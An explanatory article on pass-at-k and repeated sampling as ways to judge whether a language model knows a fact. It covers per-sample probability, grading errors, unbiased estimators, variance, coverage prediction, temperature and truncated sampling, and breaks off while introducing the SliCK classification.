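# Pass-at-k and Repeated Sampling as Criteria for Knowing a Fact

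## Sampling answers from a language model

A language model can give different answers when asked the same factual question many times, so researchers who want to measure what it knows have to decide how many tries to allow and how many must be correct. One common measure, pass-at-k, is the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. Some researchers say a model knows a fact if it gets even one of the k answers right.

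In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, a small model that Google released in 2024, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo, or more exactly Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same designation. The model assigned "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" a probability of 0.012, so 1,000 tries would yield about twelve answers of "Volvo". "Volvo Buses" did not appear in the 1,000 answers that the researchers drew. Someone who asks once will almost certainly conclude that the model doesn't know who makes the B58, but someone who asks 1,000 times and accepts a single correct answer will conclude that it does.

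### Tokens, probabilities and draws

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries or more. Given the text so far, it computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Every token gets a probability above zero, even if it would look odd in that position.

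Most answers take several tokens, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones already in place. For a question q and an answer a made of tokens a₁ to aₙ:

P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

The answer to "What is the capital of Toledo District?" is Punta Gorda. If, for example, each word is one token and a model gives "Punta" a probability of 0.30 as the first token, "Gorda" 0.90 after "Punta", and the marker that ends the answer 0.95 after that, then the answer "Punta Gorda" has a probability of 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.26. A longer sentence with the same content is a different string and has its own probability.

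Sampling draws the first token at random according to the model's next-token probabilities, appends it to the text, recomputes the distribution, and repeats until it draws the end marker. In the long run, plain sampling produces each answer with a frequency equal to the product of its token probabilities. Each try starts from the same prompt, so the tries are independent draws from the same distribution. Greedy decoding instead always takes the most probable next token, so a prompt gives only one answer. Temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before each draw.

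These probabilities don't measure truth. Training adjusts a model until it assigns high probability to the text in its training corpus, and Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that nothing in that objective refers to the world. A high probability means that an answer is typical of what people write after such words. For example, "BMW" may be typical in this sense after a question about a "B58".

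### The per-sample probability

The per-sample probability, p, is the chance that one sampled answer to a given question is correct. Under plain sampling, it equals the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that count as correct. For the B58 question, p is about 0.012, nearly all of it from "Volvo". Nobody can list every acceptable string, so researchers estimate p by sampling repeatedly and taking the fraction of answers that are correct.

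The probability p depends on the prompt and the sampling settings as well as on the model and the fact. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) use a measure of how likely a model is to answer correctly that takes the model and the temperature as arguments and averages over prompts. They gave PaLM 2-S, a Google model from 2023, each question under ten prompts, each beginning with four randomly chosen worked examples. For every prompt they took one greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at temperature 0.5. On 23 percent of the questions, the greedy answer was right under some of the ten prompts and wrong under others. The question about Toledo District was one of these, and its greedy answers included both "Belmopan" and "Punta Gorda". Greedy decoding involves no randomness, so these differences came only from the choice of worked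 examples.

In a more recent experiment, reported in *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) kept the question fixed and varied how much text the model produced before answering. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can write out its reasoning first or answer at once, and replaced the reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Single-answer accuracy rose from 20.6 percent with reasoning off to 26.2 percent with the repeated phrase on one set of factual questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on another. The stored parameters were the same throughout, and the added text held no information about the questions.

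The wording of the prompt can also affect p. *Inside-Out* told Llama and Mistral models to try their best but to output "None" if they could not answer, and gave Gemma a shorter instruction without that option. The values of p for these models therefore come from different instructions, one of which invites refusals. The paper adds that its prompts were not optimised and that a carefully crafted one might do significantly better. A low p under one prompt is thus weak evidence about how the model handles the fact in general.

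### Closed-book questions and two datasets

Tests of what a model has stored use closed-book question answering, in which the model receives the question without any documents or search tools. A correct answer must therefore come from the model's parameters or from a guess. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) named the task in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* and compared it to a closed-book exam, for which students have to memorise the material beforehand. In *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), the best model tested answered 55.3 percent of the questions correctly without tools, but performance was close to perfect when models could use them.

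Two datasets supply most of the questions in this literature. One is EntityQuestions, which Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues introduced in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021). They took 24 relations from the knowledge base Wikidata, such as place of birth or author, and used fixed templates to turn the entries into questions ("Where was Arve Furset born?"). They designed the dataset to test document search, but its plain, uniform phrasing also suits tests of recall. It is also large, with 22,075 question-answer pairs in its test portion alone, according to *Entity Retrieval for Answering Entity-Centric Questions* (2024).

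OpenAI's SimpleQA contains 4,326 short questions that human trainers wrote so that each has one indisputable answer that does not change over time, for example "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's own models was wrong. The set therefore favours facts those models missed at least some of the time, so it is useful for studying repeated sampling but poor for estimating how much a model knows overall. The cleaned version by Haas and colleagues keeps 1,000 of the questions and drops many near-duplicates, including most of the 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded.

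### Marking the answers

Every figure for p depends on a grader, the person, program or model that marks each answer against a reference answer. The oldest automatic method is exact match, which lowercases both strings, strips articles and punctuation, and checks whether they are identical. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 answers that this method had marked wrong and found that only 62 percent were truly wrong. In 20 cases the model had phrased the right answer differently, such as giving an actress's full name, Katherine Kiernan Maria Mulgrew, where the reference had Kate Mulgrew. In another 20 the model gave a valid answer that was missing from the reference list, and 17 questions had no definite answer without knowing the date or article they referred to. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated their model's accuracy at 57.8 percent, while their best models scored around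 35 percent on the same questions under automatic grading.

Aliases cause even more grading errors when the model answers freely. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues compared exact match with a second language model as grader, and checked both against 1,080 answers they had marked by hand. Exact match recognised between 19 and 40 percent of the correct answers, depending on the relation, while the model grader missed almost none. The earlier PaLM 2-S study used exact match and classed 36 percent of its questions as unknown. Its worked examples showed the model the expected format, so exact match probably missed a smaller share of correct answers there, but the model may have answered some of the "unknown" questions correctly in different words.

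Wrongly accepted answers have little effect on average accuracy but a large effect on any rule that accepts one success in many tries. On questions about who is married to whom, the model grader in *Inside-Out* accepted an estimated 130 of more than 311,000 wrong answers. The researchers asked their three models roughly 1,270 such questions, so there was about one false acceptance for every ten questions. If each fell on a different question, and the model never gave the right spouse for any of those questions, up to a tenth of the set would pass only because of grading errors. The real share is presumably lower, since false acceptances are likely to cluster on names that resemble the right one, but it grows with the number of different wrong answers a model produces.

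Correct answers can also differ in their level of detail. Both "August 4, 1961" and "1961" correctly answer the question "When was Barack Obama born?" Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) argue in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* that grading against a single level of detail underestimates what models know. When they accepted answers at several levels, a decoding method that gives a coarser answer when the model is unsure gained nearly 20 points of accuracy on average. *Inside-Out* avoids the problem by keeping four relations (spouse, manufacturer, record label and author) and dropping relations such as "Where is [X] located?", where a city, a state and a country can all be right. For numeric answers, Haas and colleagues accept a range, so for a reference of 8,282 anything from 8,199 to 8,365 is correct.

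A refusal lowers p as much as a wrong answer does, even though a model that declines to answer may still know the fact. The SimpleQA grader marks refusals separately, as "not attempted", and models differ widely in how often they refuse. Among the mid-2025 models that Haas and colleagues tested, GPT-5 attempted 94.6 percent of the questions and Claude Opus 4 only 35.5 percent. GPT-5 answered 50.9 percent of all questions correctly and Claude Opus 4 answered 19.2 percent correctly, but each was right on about 54 percent of the questions it attempted.

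Leaving refusals out of the count creates the opposite problem. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, draw eight answers per question and divide the number of correct answers by the total of correct and incorrect ones, ignoring refusals and answers at the wrong level of detail. A model that refuses seven times and is right once therefore scores 100 percent. The ignored answers made up less than 5 percent of their data, and other ways of handling them changed the results little. The choice would matter much more for a model that declines two questions in three.

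Graders also confuse refusals with errors. In *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean counterpart of SimpleQA, the automatic grader too readily marked wrong answers as "not attempted". For the one model whose outputs the researchers checked by hand, the grader agreed with human experts on this distinction 75.27 percent of the time, and 97.58 percent after they added counter-examples to its instructions. Wei and colleagues disagreed with SimpleQA's grader on only two of the 300 answers they checked, but they estimate that about 3 percent of the benchmark's questions are faulty, for instance because reputable sources contradict each other.

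The SimpleQA Verified grader marks a response as not attempted if it lists several candidate answers without settling on one. Otherwise, a model could raise its score by listing guesses until one was correct. But if the model gives the same guesses in separate samples, the grader marks each sample on its own. If one is correct, pass-at-k credits the model for a set of guesses that would earn no credit in a single response.

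### From marks to a verdict

Once the answers have marks, someone still has to say which pattern of right and wrong counts as knowing the fact. Four rules are in use or under discussion:

- One greedy answer: the fact is known if the answer from greedy decoding is correct.
- Any of k: the fact is known if at least one of k sampled answers is correct.
- Most of k: the fact is known if more than half of the k answers are correct.
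- All of k: the fact is known only if every one of the k answers is correct.

The PaLM 2-S study used a version of the any-of-k criterion to separate known from unknown facts, on the reasoning that a model that sometimes produces the right answer must have some association with the fact. Calderon and colleagues require the model to pass a majority threshold on each of four questions about the same fact, two of which ask for it in reverse.

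The first rule, which judges a model by a single answer, is the traditional one, and objections to it predate most of the alternatives. An evaluator who sees one answer cannot tell whether the model lacks the fact or holds it but failed to produce it under that phrasing, and the two problems call for different remedies. Greedy decoding can also miss the model's most probable answer, because the most probable first token may lead to an answer that is less probable as a whole. *Inside-Out* found that this second problem had a small effect. Greedy answers were right on 21.2 percent of questions on average, and choosing the most probable complete answer among 1,000 samples raised that only to 22.3 percent. However, at least one sampled answer was correct on 44 percent of questions, so a single answer missed many correct answers that repeated sampling could find. Repeated sampling also shows how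 often a model gives each answer, which is related to accuracy. When Wei and colleagues asked models the same question 100 times, the most frequent answer was more likely to be right the more often it appeared.

A single correct answer doesn't reliably show that a model knows a fact, either. Gekhman and colleagues note that a model that knows where the Empire State Building is should accept both "NYC" and "New York City", and one correct sample tests only one of these. On the B58 question, about one sample in 83 gives the correct answer, "Volvo", and the researchers suggest that it may appear only because the word is already in the question.

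## Pass-at-k and how it is estimated

Pass-at-k comes from research on code generation, where accepting one success in many tries is practical because a programmer can run every candidate program against tests and keep one that works. Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019), in *SPoC*, built systems that translate line-by-line descriptions into C++ programs and scored them by "success rate at B", the fraction of programs that a system gets right within B trials. Taking only the most probable translation worked about a quarter of the time, and their best method reached 44.7 percent with 100 trials. *Semantic Scaffolds for Pseudocode-to-Code Generation* (2020) used the same kind of score on the same dataset. The *SPoC* system tried candidates in order from most to least probable rather than at random, so it tried a new program after each failure.

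Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) replaced the ranked list with random sampling in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They called the measure pass@k, credited it to Kulal and colleagues, and applied it to Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Their test set, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Codex solved 28.8 percent of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2 percent with 100. Single-sample scores have risen a great deal since then. In *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested WeDLM-8B, a small model that solves about 73 percent of the same problems with one sample. They describe pass-at-k as a standard proxy for how widely a model explores possible solutions.

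Chen and colleagues also point out that pass-at-k is equivalent to having an oracle with the tests pick the best of the k samples. When they had to choose one of 100 samples without running the tests, their best model solved 44.5 percent of the problems, compared with 77.5 percent with the oracle. Such an oracle is realistic for code, because anyone with the tests can run them on the samples. For factual questions, only someone who already has the reference answer can pick out the correct sample, and that person has no reason to ask the model. A high pass-at-k on factual questions therefore describes the model's distribution of answers, but it may be of little benefit to a user who wants the answer.

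### The formula

If a sampled answer is correct with probability p, it is wrong with probability 1 − p. When the samples are independent, all k of them are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one is correct with probability

pass-at-k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For the B58 bus question, where p is about 0.012, this gives 11 percent at k = 10, 70 percent at k = 100 and more than 99.99 percent at k = 1,000.

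Coverage is calculated by finding pass-at-k for each question and then averaging the results. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems that Codex solves with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. At k = 10, pass-at-k for these problems is nearly 100, 84 and 5 percent, so coverage is 63 percent. Putting the average probability of 0.36 into the formula would give 99 percent, because the easy problem raises the average without making the hard one more likely to be solved.

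Sometimes researchers can read p directly from the model. In the image classification experiments in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model assigns a probability to each label, so the formula gives pass-at-k without any sampling. The answer to a factual question has too many acceptable wordings to list, so studies of factual recall have to estimate pass-at-k from samples.

### Counting subsets

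The simplest way to estimate pass-at-k is to draw k answers and record whether any is correct. This estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions equals the true value. But for any one question it can only be 0 or 100 percent, and Chen and colleagues rejected it because of its high variance.

They drew more than k samples instead, 200 per problem for values of k up to 100. Suppose that n samples contain c correct ones. Any k of the n samples could have been a run of size k, so we can work out what share of all those possible runs would have passed:

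1. The number of ways to choose k samples out of n is C(n, k), read "n choose k".
2. A run fails only if all k of its samples come from the n − c wrong ones, and there are C(n − c, k) ways to choose such a run.
3. The share of runs that fail is therefore C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), and the share that pass is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5, there are 252 possible runs. Of these, 56 contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is 196/252, or 78 percent. If n − c is smaller than k, there are too few wrong answers to fill a run, so the estimate is 100 percent. The share of runs that contain only correct answers is the estimate for the all-of-k criterion.

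This estimate is unbiased because each possible run consists of k independent draws and so passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The average over all the runs has the same expected value. The runs overlap, but that affects only how much the estimate varies. Chen and colleagues also prove the result algebraically. The number of correct samples follows a binomial distribution, so the expected share of failing runs is

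Σᵢ [C(n − i, k) / C(n, k)] × C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)^(n − i)

Because C(n − i, k) × C(n, i) equals C(n, k) × C(n − k, i), the sum becomes

(1 − p)^k × Σᵢ C(n − k, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)^(n − k − i)

The terms after the multiplication sign are all the probabilities in a binomial distribution over n − k draws, so they sum to 1. That leaves (1 − p)^k, the true probability that all k samples fail.

Calculating the binomial coefficients directly can cause numerical problems, since C(200, 100) has 59 digits. Chen and colleagues supply code that multiplies fractions instead. In the example, a draw of five of the ten answers misses the first correct answer with probability 5/10 and then misses the other with probability 4/9. Multiplying these gives the same 22 percent chance of failure.

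### The plug-in estimate

A more obvious method is to substitute c/n for p in the formula, which gives 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. With two correct answers in ten and k = 5, this plug-in estimate is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent, 11 points below the subset estimate.

The plug-in estimate is too low on average because (1 − x)^k is convex in x (its graph curves upward), so the average of its outputs is at least as large as its output at the average x. The estimate c/n is right on average, but it varies around p, which makes the average estimated chance of failure too large. Chen and colleagues explain the bias by noting that the plug-in method draws k samples with replacement from the pool of n, so it can draw the same wrong answer several times, and the k samples are no longer independent.

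In any single run, the plug-in estimate may still happen to be closer. If p is really 0.2, the true pass-at-5 is 67.2 percent, which is exactly what the plug-in method gives after two correct answers in ten. But ten samples will often contain some other number of correct answers:

| Correct answers in 10 | Chance of this if p = 0.2 | Subset estimate | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 0% | 0% |
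| 1 | 26.8% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| 2 | 30.2% | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 91.7% | 83.2% |
| 4 | 8.8% | 97.6% | 92.2% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 96.9% |
| 6 or more | 0.6% | 100% | 99% or more |
| Average | | 67.2% | 59.4% |

The bias shrinks as n grows, so the plug-in method tends to give a model a higher score when it is sampled more. Chen and colleagues found that some bias remained even when n was more than five times k. This matters for comparisons because studies differ in how many samples they take. According to *PythonSaga* (2024), the evaluation of the code model StarCoder used 200 samples per problem for models with open weights but 20 for models behind a paid interface. For a question with p = 0.1 and k = 10, the true value is 65 percent, but the plug-in estimate averages 64 percent with 200 samples and 57 percent with 20, so two identical models would appear to differ by seven points.

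### Why k cannot exceed n

The subset method needs at least k samples, and no method can give an unbiased estimate with fewer. When an estimate is computed from n samples marked right or wrong, its expected value is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, because each possible sequence of marks has a probability that is a product of n factors, each either p or 1 − p. The true value, 1 − (1 − p)^k, is a polynomial of degree k. If k is larger than n, the two can be equal at a few values of p but not at every value.

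With one sample, an estimation rule can only assign one number to a correct answer and another to a wrong one, so its expected value plotted against p is a straight line. Pass-at-2 is 2p − p², which is a curve, so no such rule can match it on average for every p. For the same reason, someone who draws 100 answers needs an extra assumption about p to estimate pass-at-1,000.

### How much the estimate varies

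*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) gives the variance of the subset estimate for one question as p(1 − p)/n at k = 1 and (1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^(2n) at k = n. The second is the variance of a single yes-or-no result, because the n samples form only one subset of size n. When k is well below n, the variance is approximately k²p(1 − p)^(2k − 1)/n.

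When p is small, the variance depends mainly on the ratio of n to k and on the true pass-at-k. For a question whose true pass-at-k is 50 percent, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points at n = k, about 32 points at n = 2k, 22 points at n = 4k and 13 points at n = 10k. Estimating pass-at-1,000 for such a question with a standard deviation of about 13 points would take 10,000 samples.

Averaging over many questions removes most of this noise. With 200 samples and k = 100, as in the Codex study, the standard deviation is at most about 32 percentage points for any one problem, but at most about 2.5 for the average of 164 problems. A coverage figure can therefore be steady even when the results for individual questions are not. *Inside-Out*, for example, drew 1,000 answers per question and found a correct one for 44 percent of questions. A second set of 1,000 answers per question would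 probably give almost the same percentage, but some of the questions with a correct answer would be different.

Small test sets do not get this benefit. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) ran 11 models 80 times on each of four mathematics competitions, some with only about 30 problems, and measured how many runs a ranking of the models needed to settle. On two of the competitions, rankings by pass-at-k at k = 2, 4 and 8 often never settled. On the other two they needed about 70 and 49 runs on average, while a Bayesian estimate of average accuracy needed about 44 and 27. The comparison favours average accuracy somewhat, because the reference ranking was based on average accuracy over all 80 runs. A model that is right half the time on every problem has the same average accuracy as one that is always right on half of them, but a very different pass-at-8, so the two measures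 can rank models differently without either being wrong. Pass-at-k is still unstable at small n, as the variance formulas show.

Hariri and colleagues add that pass-at-k has no closed-form variance, so researchers have to estimate its uncertainty by resampling their data. Other work contradicts this. *MaP* (2025) describes the exact variance as complex but closed-form, and derives a simpler approximation for large n. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives the estimator's full distribution for finite samples. For a single question, the variance is a sum over the n + 1 possible values of c, which a computer can evaluate exactly for any assumed p.

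### Predicting coverage at larger k

Drawing thousands of answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for ways to predict coverage at a large k from a few samples. Average accuracy is a poor predictor because coverage at large k depends almost entirely on how many questions have a very small p and how small it is. For example, one model could have p = 0.1 on every question, while another has values of p that follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.2 and 1.8, which also averages 0.1 but puts many questions close to zero and a few much higher. Both models have a coverage of 10 percent at k = 1. At k = 100, the first reaches more than 99.9 percent and the second 57 percent, and at k = 1,000 the second still reaches only 73 percent.

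The most common way to predict coverage at larger k is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of coverage and k and extend it. Kazdan and colleagues give several reasons why this fails. The data points are not independent, because every pass-at-k estimate for a question comes from the same count c. If some but not all of the samples are correct, the estimate at one value of k determines the estimates at all the others, so a curve through 100 values of k holds no more information than one number per question. The points also have different variances. Finally, coverage may not follow a power law, or may do so only at values of k larger than the samples reach.

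Their own method models the spread of p across questions. It has three steps:

1. Assume that the values of p across the questions follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β.
2. Find the α and β that make the observed counts of correct answers most likely. If p follows a beta distribution and the count for a given p is binomial, the counts follow a distribution called the beta-binomial, which has a simple formula.
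3. Average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution, for any k.

The average is 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β), where B is the beta function. To put samples where they matter most, the method also gives each new attempt to the question with the fewest correct answers so far, breaking ties by fewest attempts.

Kazdan and colleagues tested their method on records of 10,000 attempts per problem, covering programming contests, competition mathematics and efforts to get models to comply with harmful requests. They fitted each method to a small part of the records and compared its predictions with the coverage in the full set, for k up to 1,000. Across models and datasets, their method's predictions were the closest to the measured values. The fitted lines often predicted coverage above 100 percent. An earlier method by some of the same researchers also fitted a beta distribution, but to rounded success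 rates, and its predictions were consistently too low at large k. In a simulation with 64 problems, an average of four attempts per problem and k = 1,000, the typical error was about 0.4 percentage points for the beta-binomial fit and 17 points for the earlier method when attempts were spread evenly across problems for both.

That simulation drew its values of p from a uniform distribution, which belongs to the beta family, so the method's assumption held exactly. The values of p for real questions may not follow a beta distribution, and Kazdan and colleagues note that their prediction can then differ from the true coverage even with unlimited samples. In their example, half of the problems have p = 0.3 and the other half are impossible. With few samples, an impossible problem looks the same as a very hard one, so the prediction is too high.

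Factual recall may include both kinds of question, since some facts may be absent from a model's training data. The paper's three datasets cover code, mathematics and safety, so it is unclear how well the method would work on facts. The method also predicts only the share of questions that would pass. If a model has failed a question 50 times, the fitted distribution can give the probability of at least one correct answer in 1,000 tries, but that probability is the same for every question with 50 failures.

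### A soft threshold on p

Under the any-of-k criterion, whether a fact counts as known depends partly on chance. A run of k samples passes half the time when (1 − p)^k = 1/2, which gives

p = 1 − 2^(−1/k)

For large k, a run passes half the time when p is approximately 0.69/k. The criterion therefore works like a soft threshold on p that falls as k increases, and facts on either side of it can pass or fail. The table gives the values of p at which a run passes 5, 50 and 95 percent of the time.

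| k | Passes 5% of the time | Passes 50% of the time | Passes 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p = 5% | p = 50% | p = 95% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 6.7% | 25.9% |
| 100 | 0.051% | 0.69% | 2.95% |
| 1,000 | 0.0051% | 0.069% | 0.30% |

At k = 1,000, the value of p in the last column is almost 60 times the value in the first. Facts with p between those values can switch between "known" and "unknown" from one run to the next. If a fact's p is 0.069 percent, two separate runs of 1,000 samples disagree half the time. Runs also disagree at smaller k. At k = 100, the B58 question passes 70 percent of the time, so two runs disagree about 42 percent of the time. The same model usually fails the question at k = 10 and practically always passes it at k = 1,000.

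Two studies that use different values of k thus apply different definitions of knowledge. A study with k = 10 mostly counts facts that the model gets right more than about one time in 15, while a study with k = 1,000 mostly counts facts that it gets right more than about one time in 1,400. Their percentages of known facts are not directly comparable, even if the studies used the same model and questions.

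*QuestA* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies how models learn to solve mathematics problems through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions and so needs the model to produce at least one. It sets an explicit threshold by defining a model's capacity on a problem as the smallest set of outputs whose combined probability is at least 1 − δ, for some small δ. If every correct solution lies outside that set, about 1/δ samples have a substantial chance of containing no correct solution. If an answer has a probability of exactly 1 in 1,000, there is a 37 percent chance that 1,000 samples will all miss it. It takes about 3,000 samples to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

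### What zero correct answers rule out

The same arithmetic gives an upper bound on p when no sample is correct. If p were 0.3 percent, 1,000 independent samples would all be wrong with probability 0.997^1,000, or about 5 percent. Finding no correct answer in 1,000 samples therefore rules out a p above roughly 0.3 percent at 95 percent confidence. With only ten samples, p could still be as high as 26 percent. For large n the bound is about 3/n, so 10,000 samples with no correct answer lower it to 0.03 percent.

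"Volvo Buses" did not appear in 1,000 answers to the B58 question, but its probability could still be as high as one in 330. This limit applies to one question at a time. If a study included 1,000 questions that all had a p of 0.3 percent, about 50 of them would have no correct answer in 1,000 samples. No finite number of samples can show that p is zero. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own data, where 10,000 attempts per problem are too few to measure a p much below one in 10,000.

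### When the samples are not independent

All of these results assume that each sample is an independent draw with the same p. Repeated sampling from an unchanged prompt meets this condition if the sampling settings stay the same and the software does not reuse random numbers or return a stored answer. The condition fails if a later attempt depends on earlier ones. Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods in which a model reflects on its previous answer or repairs a program after seeing an error message. For a factual question, the equivalent would be asking "Are you sure?" in the same conversation. The second answer then comes from a prompt that contains the first, so it has a different p. Ranked lists like those Kulal and colleagues used also break the assumption, because the system never repeats a failed attempt.

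The subset formula produces a number even when the data are unsuitable. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises coding-agent evaluations that set n to the number of test cases for one submitted program instead of the number of programs. Because the tests all examine the same attempt, the result does not estimate success over repeated attempts. Counting several statements in one long response as separate samples would be a similar error on factual questions.

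Changing the prompt between samples is a less obvious problem, because it can change pass-at-k even when the model and the number of samples stay the same. Suppose a model has p = 0.5 under one of ten prompts and p = 0 under the other nine, so that its average p is 0.05. A researcher who picks one prompt at random and draws ten answers from it will find a correct one about 10 percent of the time. If the researcher picks a new prompt at random for each answer, the figure is 40 percent, and if each prompt supplies exactly one answer, it is 50 percent. The issue arises in the 2024 fine-tuning study by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, which sampled its answers under ten different prompts.

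*Pdb or Not to Be* (2026) offers an unbiased estimator for the design with one answer from each source. The paper compares software agents that find bugs in code, and estimates the chance that at least one of k different agents succeeds if each runs once. It multiplies the agents' observed failure rates together and subtracts the product from one. The estimate is unbiased because the failure rates come from separate batches of runs and each appears only once in the product. The ordinary plug-in estimate is biased because it multiplies one uncertain rate by itself k times. The same estimator would apply to a factual question, with prompts in place of agents.

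Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, keep the prompt's text the same but vary how it is split into tokens, for example by dividing "probable" into "prob" and "able". For each split they take the greedy answer, choosing the most probable token at each step. The chance that at least one of k splits leads to a correct answer rises with k and then levels off, much as ordinary pass-at-k does. Here, however, p is the share of splits whose greedy answer is correct, rather than the share of correct samples, and it can be zero for a question that the model answers correctly in one sample out of five.

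## Greedy decoding, temperature and truncated sampling

The any-of-k criterion is incomplete unless it specifies the sampling settings, because the same model can pass on a question almost every time under one setting and never under another. Suppose a question has ten possible answers, each a single token. The model gives one wrong answer a probability of 0.90, the correct answer 0.02 and each of the eight other wrong answers 0.01. A researcher draws 50 answers and counts the fact as known if any is correct.

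Sampling at temperature T divides every logit by T before the softmax. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they sum to 1. Temperature 0.5 squares the probabilities, which gives 0.81, 0.0004 and eight values of 0.0001. These sum to 0.8112, so p falls from 2 percent to 0.0004/0.8112, or about 0.05 percent. Temperature 2 takes square roots, and p rises to 7.5 percent.

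Truncated sampling removes improbable tokens before the draw and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold. (The k and p in these names are unrelated to the k samples in pass-at-k and the per-sample probability p.) In the example, the wrong answer alone reaches a threshold of 0.9, so top-p sampling removes the other nine.

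| Setting | p | Passes with 50 samples | Passes with 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 7.5% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| Temperature 1 | 2.0% | 64% | over 99.99% |
| Temperature 1, top-p at 0.95 | 2.1% | 65% | over 99.99% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.05% | 2% | 39% |
| Temperature 1, top-p at 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 0 | 0 |

More samples can make up for a low temperature, but not for truncation or greedy decoding, which reduce p to exactly zero. Small software details can also decide the verdict. If a program requires the total probability to exceed 0.9 rather than just reach it, the correct answer remains available for sampling, and the chance of a pass in 50 samples is 67 percent.

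The order of the steps matters too. Aboulalaâ gives the usual order as temperature, then top-k, then top-p. With temperature 2 followed by top-p at 0.9, nine of the ten answers remain and the model passes 98 percent of the time. If a program applies top-p first, only the wrong answer remains and temperature has no effect. The order doesn't matter for top-k, because temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens.

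A higher temperature does not always raise p. A real model also gives a tiny probability to every other token in its vocabulary. If 50,000 of these tokens have a probability of one in ten million each, their probabilities add up to only 0.5 percent at temperature 1. But at temperature 2, their combined weight is about eight times that of the ten answers, and p drops to 0.8 percent. Keeping only the 40 most probable tokens would bring p back to about 7.4 percent.

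### Why greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer

Greedy decoding picks the most probable next token without accounting for what can follow it. Suppose a model answers a question about a city with "New" at a probability of 0.40, "Boston" at 0.35 and "Chicago" at 0.25. After "New", it continues with "York" at 0.5, "Haven" at 0.3 and "Orleans" at 0.2. Greedy decoding returns "New York", which has a probability of only 0.20, compared with 0.35 for "Boston". If Boston is correct, a test based on greedy decoding counts the fact as unknown, although ten samples would include at least one correct answer 99 percent of the time.

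Lowering the temperature doesn't fix this, because temperature acts on each token, not on whole answers. At temperature 0.1, the model answers "Boston" 21 percent of the time, and that share falls to zero as the temperature approaches zero. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates the same point with a four-token example, in which a sequence with a less probable second token has a probability of 0.054, higher than the greedy sequence's.

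Beam search reduces the problem by keeping several partial answers at each step and extending all of them. But the most probable string isn't always a good answer. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of generation methods, cites a study of machine translation in which an exact search for the most probable output often returned an empty string. Short strings have an advantage because their probability is a product of fewer terms. For a factual question, the most probable string may also differ from the most probable answer, since one answer's probability can be split between strings such as "NYC" and "New York City".

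In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) studied whether models reproduce their training text. They gave Llama 1 13B, a Meta model from 2023, the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Under top-k sampling with 40 tokens, the exact continuation had a probability of 0.143, so the model would write it about one time in seven. The greedy continuation differed from the book, so a test based on greedy decoding would classify the passage as not memorised. *Inside-Out* found that the effect is small for short factual answers.

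### Four classes of known and unknown facts

In their 2024 study of PaLM 2-S, Gekhman and colleagues combined greedy and sampled answers in a scheme called SliCK, which sorts facts into four classes. The worked examples in each of the study's ten prompts were questions of the same type as the new one. One prompt listed the occupations of Nicolas Roeg (film director), Crystal Geoffré (actor), Maurice Blondel (philosopher) and Javier de Burgos (politician), and ended with the question "What kind of work does Ron Konopka do?" (geneticist).

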